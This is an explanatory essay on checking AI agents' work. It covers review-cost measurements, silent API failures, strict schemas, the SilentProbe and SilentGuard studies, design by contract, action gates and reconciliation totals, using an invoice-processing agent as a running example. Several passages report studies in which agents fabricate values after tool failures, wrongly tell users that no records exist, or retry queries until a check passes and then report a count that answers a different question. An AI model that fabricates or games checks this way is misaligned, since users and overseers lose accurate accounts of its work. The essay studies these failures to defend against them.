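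The checker is usually much simpler than the algorithm, and *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, by Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, points out that the user has to trust only the checker. An agent can rarely supply a witness in this strict sense, but even weaker evidence can lower the ratio. Instead of reporting "no duplicates found", the invoice agent can show the ledger search it ran and the rows that came back. A clerk can then see immediately if the agent searched for the wrong supplier. The harness should copy this evidence from its own log, because the model might misreport it.

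The same approach helps when the checker is another model. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent system that gives its verifier one claim, the supporting evidence and the requirement the claim must meet. A verifier that has to redo the whole task may just add a second chain of errors.

Human checkers save time largely by reviewing less material. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents and found that only a quarter of the steps mattered for verifying the answer. Their system selects the relevant pages and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place. For example, a user who wanted the cheapest apartment in Detroit can see that the agent searched the wrong city. The system found 86% of the relevant pages. On tasks they completed correctly, the 14 participants checked answers faster with it.

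People can check work faster without checking it more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations sooner, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent's wrong answer than users of the old interface.

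### How long people take to review agents' work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, provides the most useful measurements. On 220 of the tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. At typical wages, that is $361 against $86, so review took 27% as long as doing the work and cost 24% as much. The experts estimated their own working times, and other experts validated the estimates. The review times come from graders who compared finished documents and were not trying to find every error, and two graders agreed on the better document only 71% of the time. The share of errors they caught is therefore unknown.

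Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated whether delegation saves time if the expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally when the result isn't good enough. If H is the expert's working time, R the review time and w the share of results that are good enough, the expected time is R + (1 − w)H, ignoring the few minutes the model takes. This is less than H only if R/H < w, so the ratio of review time to working time must be lower than the success rate.

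GPT-4o's work beat the human version 12.5% of the time, which was below that threshold, so using it slowed the expert to 0.87 times the unaided speed. Retrying slowed the expert further, because every attempt required another review. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time and completed tasks 90 times faster than the experts, but review and rework reduced the gain to 1.12 times. Even a model that always succeeded would make the expert at most 3.7 times faster if each review still took 109 minutes. These figures don't account for catastrophic mistakes or for the review that human work often needs.

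Records from software projects show how much reviewing people do, which may be less than the work needs. Agents usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody must accept before it becomes part of the project. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' changes faster than people's in every month it covered, from about May 2025. Among projects that accept some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went through without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. When changes are reviewed, the reviewers may be automated. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 58% of the reviewed agent pull requests had only automated reviewers, and 8% had only human ones.

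According to *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), projects accept some changes instantly, while others go through repeated revisions and still fail, a split that averages also hide. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The 239 practitioners in the paper's own survey were more willing to review an agent's change if it was limited in scope and came with reasons, evidence of testing, and a person accountable for it.

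### A decision where checking costs more than doing

Suppose a company needs one figure from each of 10,000 old contracts, stored as PDFs with irregular tables. *LLM's Verification Problem* uses a similar job as an example of a task that is nearly as hard to check as to do. A clerk who earns $30 an hour takes 3 minutes to find a figure, which costs $1.50. To check the agent's figure, the clerk must find it in the contract and then spend 12 seconds comparing the two, for a total of $1.60. Checking costs 1.07 times as much as doing the work by hand, so a full check can't save money even if the agent is always right.

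The agent charges 5 cents per contract and gets 4% of the figures wrong. The company could also have the agent deliver an image of the table cell with each figure. The clerk can compare the image with the figure in 20 seconds, but will miss an error if the image comes from the wrong table. Assume that this check catches three-quarters of the errors and raises no false alarms. Assume also that the clerk looks up each flagged figure again, and that the clerk's own searches are always right.

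| Option | Total cost | Wrong figures left |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $500 | 400 |
| Agent with images, clerk compares | about $2,620 | 100 |
| Clerk does the job | $15,000 | 0 |
| Agent, clerk repeats every search | $16,500 | 0 |

The images cost about $2,120 extra and prevent 300 errors, or about $7 per error. Having the clerk do the whole job costs a further $12,380 and prevents the remaining 100 errors, or about $124 per error. The company should use the agent's figures unchecked if a wrong figure costs it less than $7. It should pay for the comparison with images if a wrong figure costs between $7 and $124, and have the clerk do the job without the agent if it costs more than $124.

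## Tools that reject requests they cannot understand

A tool can stop some errors before it produces a result by rejecting requests it can't interpret. Suppose the invoice agent requests all earlier ledger entries for supplier 4471, but calls the filter "supplier" when the ledger software expects "supplier_id". Strict software returns an error that names the unknown filter, while lenient software ignores the filter, returns entries for every supplier and reports success.

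*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) traces lenient handling to a principle of the early internet, "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". Specifications were imperfect and programmers read them differently, so some tolerance kept the network running. Leniency also helps old and new software work together. The IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the internet standard for web requests, advises designers of new login schemes to have software ignore parameters it doesn't know, because otherwise new ones would be hard to add while old software is in use.

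A human programmer can work with a tool that ignores a filter it doesn't understand. The programmer writes the call once, sees from the first results that the filter has no effect, and corrects it before the finished program sends the call thousands of times. An agent writes a new call for each task from the tool's description, and usually nobody looks at the rows that come back. Thomson and Schinazi argue that leniency does harm over time even among programmers, because tolerated mistakes spread until all new software has to cope with them. They recommend "virtuous intolerance", meaning fatal errors that make somebody fix the fault.

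### Empty, misunderstood or denied

Before posting an invoice, the agent searches the ledger for an earlier copy. Three quite different outcomes can reach it as a successful response with an empty list:

| Outcome | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matched | The supplier has never sent this invoice before | Post the invoice |
| The ledger did not understand the request | The agent wrote the invoice number with a hyphen, and the ledger stores it without one | Correct the request and search again |
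| The ledger denied access | The agent's account can read only this year's entries | Report that it could not rule out a duplicate |

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, a 2026 audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, found the first two on the same clinical-trials service. For a trial without posted results, the tool returned a success status and an empty field, although the service's website shows "No Results Posted". An agent looking for violations of a reporting law also got an empty response when it searched for "FDAAA 801 violations" instead of the correct term, "FDAAA 801".

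Systems are often designed to make denied access look like an empty result. The PostgreSQL database lets an administrator restrict which rows each user sees. In an example from its *Row Security Policies*, an administrator who connects over the network, against the policy, sees zero rows in a password table and gets no error. Similarly, a web server may respond "not found" instead of "forbidden" to hide that a page exists, according to MDN's *403 Forbidden*. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) explains that telling users they may not view certain records reveals that those records exist.

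There is good reason to hide from strangers that data has been withheld, but less reason to hide it from a company's own agent. PostgreSQL has a setting that raises an error whenever a policy would remove rows from a result. Its documentation recommends the setting for backups, where silently missing rows could be disastrous. A search for duplicate invoices needs the same protection. So do diagnostic tools, because one that is denied access may return nothing and make a broken system look healthy.

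An outage can also produce an empty list. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, warns that an entry may be missing because it has not reached the index yet or because the index is down. It recommends looking up the exact identifier when the caller needs a definite answer.

### SilentProbe's three calls

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, developed a way to test from outside whether a server has actually used a filter. Their main example is a commercial people-search service, which writes a range of 51 to 200 employees with a comma. All four of these calls returned the success code 200 and no error:

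| Seniority filter | Employee range | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | none | 160,884 |

The service doesn't recognize the term "vice_president", so it finds nobody. It also can't parse a range written with a hyphen, but it discards the range and returns the same number of records as it would without one. The second error is harder to notice because 160,884 records look like a good result.

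The probe makes the same comparison automatically. It sends one call without the filter, one with a valid filter, and one with an altered filter, such as a synonym for the value, a different format or a misspelled parameter name. It then compares the number of records and the first five records in each response. If the altered call gives the same result as the valid one, the server interpreted the filter correctly. If it gives the same result as the call without a filter, the server dropped the filter. An empty response is a silent failure if the valid call found records. Any other difference means the server reinterpreted the value. An error message counts as a visible failure.

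The probe sends the unfiltered call twice to allow for data that changes between calls. It can't test a filter if even the valid value doesn't change the result. Li and colleagues excluded 42 of 135 parameters for this reason. Some servers may ignore every value of these parameters, so the true number of silent failures could be higher.

### Constraints in schemas and in prose

A schema is a machine-readable description of a tool's parameters. It can specify each parameter's type, permitted values, format or numeric range, and a program can reject any call that breaks these rules. No program can enforce a constraint that appears only in a sentence for human readers.

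Li and colleagues audited 2,501 public API descriptions (an API is the set of calls that a service accepts from other programs). Of the 721,320 parameters, only 15.2% had a constraint that software could check, and 7.5% had a list of permitted values. Many of the others may not need a constraint, since a free-text field can accept almost anything. But 40.1% of the descriptions included at least one constraint in prose that was missing from the schema.

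The researchers then sent 219 altered calls to live services from 27 vendors and excluded those that the services interpreted correctly. In the remaining calls, the services returned an explicit error in all 111 cases where the parameter had machine-checkable constraints, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where the constraints were stated only in prose.

All the calls in the experiment went through Monid, a service that gives customers access to many vendors' APIs and first checks each call against the schema. Monid's validator raised 110 of the 111 honest errors, so those calls never reached a vendor. The experiment therefore shows that software between the agent and the vendor can enforce a constraint once it is in the schema, and a company's own harness could do the same. The contrast doesn't show that vendors with better schemas run servers that return honest errors more often.

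Li and colleagues disclose their affiliation with the company that operates Monid, and their conclusion favours services like it. However, they released an identifier for every call so others can look up the result, and their audit of public documents didn't depend on Monid.

The validator also gave more useful error messages. All 113 of its rejections named the faulty parameter and listed the permitted values, so an agent could use them to correct its call. The 14 rejections from vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which leaves an agent to guess what was wrong. Monid still missed some invalid requests. When the researchers sent five endpoints a parameter that their schemas didn't mention, four ignored it and returned normal results. A strict schema therefore has to forbid undeclared parameters explicitly.

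### What agents do with a silent failure

Twelve models then received ordinary requests, such as finding information security staff at US companies. When a parameter's description listed all its permitted values, only 9 of 178 attempts failed silently. The department filter accepted eighteen terms, but its description gave only one, "executive", as an example, and all 88 attempts failed. Li and colleagues found the accepted terms by trial and error and added them to the schema as a fixed list. With no other change, failures fell to 0 of 89.

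A call can return records and still be wrong. "Engineering" was not an accepted department, and the recovered terms include no obvious equivalent, so an agent looking for engineers may choose a related department instead. Similarly, a car-listing service was described as accepting "used or new". When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 cases and got plausible but wrong listings. The three-call probe can't detect this error because the request is valid. Adding the undocumented term for certified cars to the schema fixed the problem.

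The researchers also ran the agents through to a final answer. In 94 of 192 runs, the last search returned no records. The agents tried another value in only 11 of these (12%), which the paper counts as detecting the failure, and never found one that worked. One agent tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was "it". Another removed the filter and received 42.6 million records.

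In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. Most answers included some caution, which is more honest than giving none, but the user knows less about the search than the agent does and is less able to find the mistake.

Long parameter lists add to the risk. When the researchers showed the models all twenty parameters of one tool, two of the models filled in a field on every call even though they could not have known its value. Giving an agent only the parameters it needs avoids many of these guesses.

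### When the tool reports the failure

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (*Fabrication After Tool Failure*, 2026) tested whether agents are more honest when a tool reports its own failure. They wrote 1,024 requests for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. Their main analysis used 688 of the requests and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they told to base its answer on the tool's output. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value the tool's response didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one.

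When the response had the status "error", none of the answers were dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the data was unusable, the rate of dishonest answers ranged from 3.5% for truncated data to 45.3% for redacted data, and was 8.1% for empty results. The 45.3% figure probably overstates how often the model invented something believable, because Sethi and colleagues also counted answers that repeated the unusable text, and most readers would notice a balance of "[REDACTED]".

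Agents sometimes fabricate answers even when a tool returns an explicit error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents longer tasks and changed only what the tool returned at one fixed point. The agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit denial. Withholding the misleading data accounted for most of the improvement, and explaining why there was no data added a smaller gain. This is a strong argument against silently dropping filters, because doing so gives the agent the kind of plausible data that misled it most.

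Instructions to the model can help when it can see that a tool has failed. Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin its answer with "retrieval_status: FAILED" if the tool had returned nothing usable, and with "retrieval_status: OK" otherwise. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, and the harness can read the status line and stop the run. But every tool response in the test was unusable, so we don't know how often the model would report a failure when the data was good. Kaynar and colleagues tried a more general instruction to be honest about missing data. It reduced fabrication after permission errors from 15% to 6%, but didn't help after partial results, because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

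It is safer for code to turn silent failures into explicit errors before the model reads them, as Sethi and colleagues propose. For the duplicate search, the company can put a small wrapper program around the ledger software. The wrapper checks the request against a strict schema and returns one of four outcomes: matches found, no match, invalid request or access denied. It also returns the filters and the period that the search covered, so that no match this year isn't mistaken for no match at all.

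### What strictness costs

Checking a request against a schema takes no model call and almost no time, and it can prevent many wrong answers. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports that rejecting undocumented parameter names cut wrong answers on nine real APIs from 89.8% to 21.0%. The complete SilentProbe research campaign cost less than $8.

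The bigger job is keeping the schema up to date. If the company adds a department and nobody updates the list, the tool will reject valid requests. These false alarms are easy to diagnose, because the error message includes the rejected value. Generating the list from the program that uses it avoids most of the work. Li and colleagues suspect that this is why parameters whose allowed values were given only in prose were rarer in public API documents (0.3%) than in Monid's catalogue (2.4%). Some parameters need no list. Every model used "en" for English without guidance, because the standard language codes are common knowledge.

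A vendor that suddenly rejects unknown filters will also break any customer's program that has sent a misspelled one for years. Thomson and Schinazi accept that some software may have to be excluded, but advise vendors to plan the change and give customers time to adapt. The Internet Architecture Board published their document with "broad but not unanimous approval", and some engineers doubted that the advice applies everywhere.

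A server can also let each client choose between strict and lenient handling, using a preference defined in *Prefer Header for HTTP* (Snell, 2014). FHIR, the health-data standard from HL7, uses this preference for searches. FHIR servers should normally ignore unknown parameters, partly because other software on the route may add some, but a client can request an error instead. The server doesn't have to comply, but it must return the parameters it used, so a harness can compare them with the request and stop if one is missing. A company can more easily make its own wrapper strict, because the agent is the wrapper's only client and no older programs would break.

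No schema can express every requirement. Some services accept all their filters inside one free-text query, where a check on parameter names doesn't cover them. A schema can require that an amount be a positive number, but not that it match the invoice. If the agent searches for supplier 4417 when the invoice lists 4471, even a strict tool will accept the request if supplier 4417 exists.

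## Assertions and invariants on tool results

A program has to compare the request with the invoice to notice that an agent has confused supplier 4417 with 4471. It also needs something to compare the response with, so that it can catch a wrong one. Programmers write these comparisons as assertions, which are statements about the data that must be true at a given point in a program. The program tests each assertion as it runs and raises an error if one is false.

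Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, organised assertions into a method that treats a call from one part of a program to another as a contract between a client and a supplier. In Meyer's example of a Paris courier, the client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must then deliver it within four hours. In software, the client's duties are the precondition, which must be true before the call, and the supplier's duties are the postcondition, which must be true after it. *Design by Contract and Assertions*, a tutorial for Meyer's programming language Eiffel, gives the example of a square-root function. Its precondition is that the input is not negative, and its postcondition is that the square of the result equals the input, apart from rounding. Testing the postcondition takes one multiplication and doesn't require knowing how the function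 found the root.

A failed assertion also narrows down the source of the fault. A false precondition means the caller made a mistake, while a false postcondition means the called routine did. In an agent's run, the caller is the model and the routine is the tool.

Meyer's third type of assertion, the invariant, must be true when the program creates an object and after every operation on it, though not necessarily during one. In a ledger, for example, debits must equal credits between postings but may differ halfway through one. Meyer credits these ideas to Floyd and Hoare, who used them from the late 1960s to prove programs correct. For agents, "invariant" has the broader meaning of a property that must hold for every correct result, whatever the input.

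Meyer saw checking assertions at run time mainly as a debugging aid. By default, Eiffel checked only preconditions, because programmers could usually trust a released library more than their own new code. That trust is less justified in an agent harness, because the model writes a new call every time and an outside company may change the tool without notice. The harness should therefore check both the preconditions on the call and the postconditions on the result in normal operation.

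### Exact and learned checks

An exact check tests a property that every correct result must have. If every record in a response should come from supplier 4471, a single record from another supplier proves that something went wrong. A learned check tests a pattern inferred from past good results. If a supplier's last 50 invoices were all between €200 and €2,000, an invoice for €9,000 breaks the pattern but may still be correct.

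SilentGuard, which Dip and colleagues built to catch silent API failures, sets the estimated false-alarm rate of an exact check to zero. For a learned check, it estimates the rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of good results on which the pattern has held. For the 50 invoices, this gives about 1.9%. The harness withholds a value only if the estimate is 1% or less, which for a learned check requires at least 98 good results. Otherwise it shows the value with a warning.

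Learned checks are weak against silent errors because a wrong value often looks normal. Outcome Monitors is a system that attaches warnings to unusual responses. In Dip and colleagues' main experiment, its learned patterns flagged 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of fault-free ones.

Even when nobody knows the right answer, an exact check is possible because related answers can contradict one another. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. A user can easily confirm that every road on the route exists, but not that there is no shorter route. If every road has the same length in both directions, however, the user can run the program again from the destination to the start and check that the distance is the same. The user can also check that the shortest routes to and from a point on the original route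 add up to the original distance. In the example, these extra runs expose a bug even though the original answer looked plausible.

A metamorphic relation is a rule that connects the results of several related runs. Chen and colleagues recommended using such rules in live systems as well as in testing, provided that the extra runs don't change any production data. If the results break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, but results that satisfy it may still all contain the same error.

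### The count identity

SilentGuard applies a metamorphic relation to counts. Suppose an agent queries a catalogue for the number of human tissue samples from the liver. The catalogue has 120 human samples, 30 of them from the liver. The documentation gives the wrong name for the tissue filter, so the server ignores the agent's filter and returns 120 with a success code, which looks like a normal response.

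The harness then sends two more queries, one for human samples that are not from the liver and one for all human samples. The results must satisfy the count identity:

records that meet all conditions + records that meet all but the last and not the last = records that meet all but the last

| Query | Working server | Server that ignores the tissue filter |
|---|---|---|
| Human and liver | 30 | 120 |
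| Human and not liver | 90 | 120 |
| Human | 120 | 120 |

The identity holds on the working server, where 30 + 90 = 120, but fails on the faulty one, where 120 + 120 = 240. The harness can therefore detect that the faulty server did not answer the query, without having the correct answer, 30.

If the server ignored "human" instead of "liver", this sum would still balance, so the harness repeats the test for each condition. That takes two extra queries per condition. Dip and colleagues found that the harness could run fewer queries by testing the conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure. This caught 97.2% of faulty results with an average of 2.3 extra queries. Testing just one randomly chosen condition caught 88.4%.

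The identity is exact only if the server counts every record as either meeting the condition or not meeting it. In SQL, comparing a missing value with anything gives "unknown", and the query leaves the record out. *No More Nulls!* (2023) shows that even a query for rows where x equals x drops those where x is missing. If 10 of the 120 human samples have no recorded tissue, a working server returns 30 for liver and 80 for not liver. These add up to 110 instead of 120, so the harness raises a false alarm. A third query for samples with no recorded tissue would fix this, but SilentGuard doesn't send one. Estimated totals, or records added between two queries, can also break the identity. It held on all 25 queries that Dip and colleagues tried on live services, but that is a small sample.

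Some errors don't change the sum. If the server matches only the beginning of each term, "liver" may also match six samples labelled "liver cyst", and 36 + 84 still equals 120. An API that answers every query from the same false data will pass almost any test of this type. Dip and colleagues built such an API, and the full check caught at most 2.8% of its wrong counts.

APIs often ignore invalid filters. Dip and colleagues sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, and 11 of them responded to at least one with a success code and a wrong or incomplete result. Ten ignored a misnamed filter. The worst overcount came from the chemistry database ChEMBL, which returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Three services dropped a filter when its value contained a typo. Of the 14 services tested with an oversized page request, six returned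 fewer records than requested without reporting an error.

### Warning the agent or withholding the value

After a check fails, either the agent or the harness can decide what to do next. To compare these options, Dip and colleagues built a benchmark in which agents count the records in a 400-record catalogue that meet two or three conditions. The server returns only the count, so the agent can't inspect the records. They introduced six faults, such as dropping the last filter, replacing "and" with "or", or reporting no more than five records. Each fault came with a success code and recurred on every call. Seven open-weight models attempted 36 tasks twice under each fault and twice without faults.

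| What the harness does | Wrong answers under faults | Correct answers under faults | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Adds a warning when the count check fails | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Adds a warning and permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| Blocks on the verdict of a judge that can't see the check's queries | 70.8% | 16.7% | 83.7% |
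| Blocks on the verdict of a judge that sees them | 6.1% | 3.5% | 81.7% |
| Withholds the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

Almost all the remaining answers under faults were that the count could not be determined.

The judge was another language model. Without the extra queries, it could not tell a wrong count from a right one, so letting it block answers achieved little. With the queries, it flagged 82.4% of faulty runs, but this helped only if the harness acted on the verdict. When the judge only advised the agent, 71.2% of answers were still wrong.

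The agents noticed the warnings. In an earlier version of the experiment, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still reported the flagged count in 64.4% of the warned runs. Allowing agents to abstain made a large difference, which suggests that many had assumed they must give a number, but error rates ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When agents were allowed to abstain but had no failed check to act on, 73.3% of their answers were wrong.

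SilentGuard prevents the agent from answering with a count that fails the check. When a count fails, the harness repeats the call once in case the fault was temporary. If the new count also fails, the harness deletes it from the response and sends the agent a message that the value could not be verified. The agent can try a different query, but the harness rejects any final answer that doesn't come from a verified query. After two rejections, the harness itself returns the answer that the count cannot be determined. The verified query must also have at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. Otherwise, an agent could verify the number of human samples and report it as the number of human liver samples.

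Deleting the failed count was important. In a variant that accepted only verified counts but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong overall, and 24.8% were wrong for the worst model. In about half of these cases, the agent tried other queries until one passed, then reported that query's count even though the query answered a different question.

Three commercial models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series behaved similarly. Their average rate of wrong answers under faults fell from 70.2% without a guard to 0.5% with SilentGuard. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the three when the server worked (98.6%) but the most often wrong when it failed (89.4%). A warning reduced Sol's errors to 11.3% but left GPT-5.6 Terra at 53.9% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 63.2%. When the models had to run the count check themselves, 4.5% of their answers under faults were wrong, but they solved 20.4% of the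 fault-free tasks, probably because they refused most of them. Dip and colleagues could not release the logs of the benchmark runs with these models, so nobody else can recount the results.

### A simpler check on real services

The benchmark's faults were chosen to suit the count check, so a test on real services gives a better idea of what the check adds. In Dip and colleagues' test on nine public APIs, the documentation gave one filter name slightly wrong. The parameter check alone, which rejects undocumented names, left 21.0% of answers wrong and 70.8% correct. SilentGuard did no better, with 21.3% wrong and 69.5% correct. When the parameter check rejects a request, the agent sees the permitted names and can usually correct it, whereas a failed invariant shows only that something is wrong.

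Invariants are more useful when a parameter's name is valid but its value is not. In another test, the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife observations, gave the wrong date format. The service ignored dates in that format, and with the parameter check alone every answer was wrong. SilentGuard repeated each query with a different date and withheld the count if it stayed the same. This reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct and the rest were "cannot be determined". Four of the seven wrong answers got through because the live total changed slightly between the two queries, so the ignored date appeared to have an effect.

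The count identity would have helped little with the errors that SilentGuard missed on the nine services. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 of these wrong answers on services that take a free-text query, and the identity would have caught eight. In 14 cases, the agent had dropped one of the conditions, so the query had nothing left to split. In the other 38, the agent had written a query that the service answered consistently but that didn't match the task, for example by searching for plain words instead of searching a particular field. An invariant can't detect that the agent sent the wrong query, because it only tests how the service answered the query it received.

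### What abstaining costs

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. On the benchmark, correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Much of this loss probably comes from the fault in which the server ignores the word "not". The agent's query doesn't contain "not", so its count is usually right. The harness's comparison query does, so it returns a wrong number and the sum check fails. A failed exact check therefore proves that the API is faulty, but the reported value may still be right.

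The overall trade-off depends on how often faults occur. If a fault affects a quarter of the tasks, SilentGuard answers 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of its answers are wrong. Unguarded agents answer 90%, and 24.6% of their answers are wrong. SilentGuard may suit a company that can send the unanswered tasks to a clerk, but it may not suit one that needs an immediate answer to every query.

These figures apply only to faults that the check was designed to catch. After fixing the code, Dip and colleagues wrote six new fault types and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All 53 remaining wrong counts had passed the identity, mostly because the server matched word stems instead of exact terms. On these faults, withholding answers is better than having no guard if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about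 half the value of a correct one. When the task was to list records instead of counting them, the threshold under new faults rose to 1.9 times the value of a correct answer, because SilentGuard also withheld most of the correct lists.

If the harness repairs a failed value instead, it can release a wrong value marked as verified. Dip and colleagues tried such repairs by recalculating failed counts in other ways, such as subtracting one count from another, and accepting a result if it passed its own check. This worked well on the original faults, with 57.3% of answers correct and 3.0% wrong. On the new ones, the harness released 102 wrong counts out of 216, and 49 of these were repairs it had marked as verified. When part of the database timed out, the original count was right in 16 of 36 tests, but the repaired count was right in only two. A new calculation from the same incomplete data can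 be just as wrong as the old one, and marking it as verified makes the error harder to catch because users have no reason to check it.

SilentGuard needs no second model. A faulty run took 18.9 seconds with it and 9.2 without a guard, and used nearly three times as many tokens because the agent took more turns. The judge that saw the check's queries took 47.2 seconds. The larger obstacle is that some tools offer nothing to compare. Of 84 operations documented by 13 public APIs, 61 allow an exact check of the result, including all 43 searches and lists but only 5 of the 16 lookups by identifier.

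### Conditions written for each tool

Where no general identity exists, a programmer can write conditions for a particular tool. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a precondition and a postcondition and keeps a separate record of verified facts. The agent can use a tool only if these facts satisfy the tool's precondition. If the result fails the postcondition, the system discards it and tries another tool.

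Liu and colleagues tested how much preconditions and postconditions each contributed by removing them separately. With GPT-5.2, the full system averaged a success rate of 57.0% on three groups of tasks involving maps, code repositories and financial data. The rate fell to 52.5% without preconditions and to 46.2% without postconditions. The three groups contain only 118 tasks, so the 4.5-point drop without preconditions amounts to about five tasks.

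ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all tool calls, but some of those rejections may have been wrong. In one example from the paper, a user asks about the weather in New York, and the first tool returns the temperature and the word "sunny". The postcondition also requires humidity, which the user didn't ask for, so the system discards a usable answer and calls another service. Rejections of empty results, which made up 6.3% of all calls, carry a similar risk. A company that searches for earlier copies of an invoice, for example, hopes to find none. ToolGate's postconditions also check only one response at a time, so a plausible count of 120 liver samples would pass even if it were wrong.

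Preconditions are most valuable before actions that are hard to undo. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested them in simulated airline customer service, where the booking tool carried out any well-formed request, even if company policy forbade it. In 78% of the failed runs, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. The researchers added four gates, small programs that read the current booking and either allow a proposed change or reject it with a reason. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't permit.

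With GPT-4o-mini, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, the customer lies to obtain a cancellation. The gate checks the booking instead of relying on what the customer says, so agents with the gates handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 for agents without them.

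Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 rejections were all correct. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 rejections were correct. When Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time from a slightly larger set, the success rate fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. A programmer can misread the policy and code the mistake into a gate, so each gate needs its own count of true and false alarms. The researchers wrote the gates and tested them on the same tasks, which may overstate the benefit. Gates also brought no improvement in a retail simulation whose tools already enforced their own rules.

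Blocking an action doesn't complete the task. In one case, the agent repeatedly triggered the same gate and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues also designed their harness to let a call through if the gate crashed. This avoids false alarms but treats an unknown result as a pass, which is a poor choice for payments.

For the invoice agent, a gate could reject any payment whose supplier number differs from the one on the invoice, which would catch the confusion between 4417 and 4471. It could also reject payment of an invoice already marked as paid. Meyer points out that when several processes run at once, another process may change the data between the test and the action. Two agents could both find invoice 88 unpaid and then both pay it. To prevent this, the payment system must test the status and record the payment in a single operation.

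Gates take little computation to run. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a written policy into rules that ordinary code then applies. The translation took 40 model calls for each version of the policy, and each decision after that took about three microseconds. Having a language model review every proposed change instead took 347 calls over 250 simulated conversations, with no significant difference in task success.

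### Two invariants for the invoice run

On each of the 200 invoices, the net amount plus tax must equal the total, give or take a cent for rounding. Suppose an invoice shows a net amount of €1,000.00, tax of €240.00 and a total of €1,240.00. If the extraction tool reads the total as €12.40, the check fails and the harness stops the posting. The formula must also include any discounts and deposits, or correct invoices will fail the check.

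The harness should take all three figures from the text of the invoice, not from the agent's ledger entry. An agent that mistakes the total for the net amount and adds tax again would post €1,240.00 + €297.60 = €1,537.60, which balances. Even with figures from the invoice, the check misses an error that affects all three equally. If the extraction tool moved every decimal point two places to the left, it would return €10.00 + €2.40 = €12.40, which also balances.

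The search for duplicates needs a different invariant. Suppose the ledger has 37 entries from supplier 4471, and the agent searches for invoice "A-1093" but finds nothing because the ledger stores it as "A1093". The count identity doesn't reveal the problem, because 0 entries with that number plus 37 without it make 37.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a better way to test a program that reports an item as missing is to search for one that is certainly there. The harness can take an invoice from supplier 4471 that the company has already posted, copy its number as printed, and search for it the same way it searched for A-1093. If the ledger doesn't return that entry, the empty result for A-1093 proves nothing, and the harness should report that it could not rule out a duplicate. This test takes one extra query per search. It doesn't work for a supplier with no posted invoices, and it won't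 detect an old invoice that the supplier has sent again under a new number.

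## Reconciliation totals

Checking that each invoice's net amount and tax add up to its total can't reveal that the agent skipped an invoice or posted the right amount under the wrong supplier. To find these errors, the company has to compare the whole batch of invoices with the whole set of ledger entries. It can do this with a control total, a count or sum that it computes separately at two points in a process and then compares.

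Varsity Tutors' *evaluate input processing and output controls* traces reconciliation totals to the 1960s, when mainframe operators needed to verify that an overnight run had processed every punched card. The simplest is a record count. A financial total adds up the amounts. A hash total adds up numbers whose sum means nothing, such as employee or supplier numbers. The dictionary entry *batch control* explains that a hash total is used only for the comparison, though an auditor may also use a meaningful total for something else.

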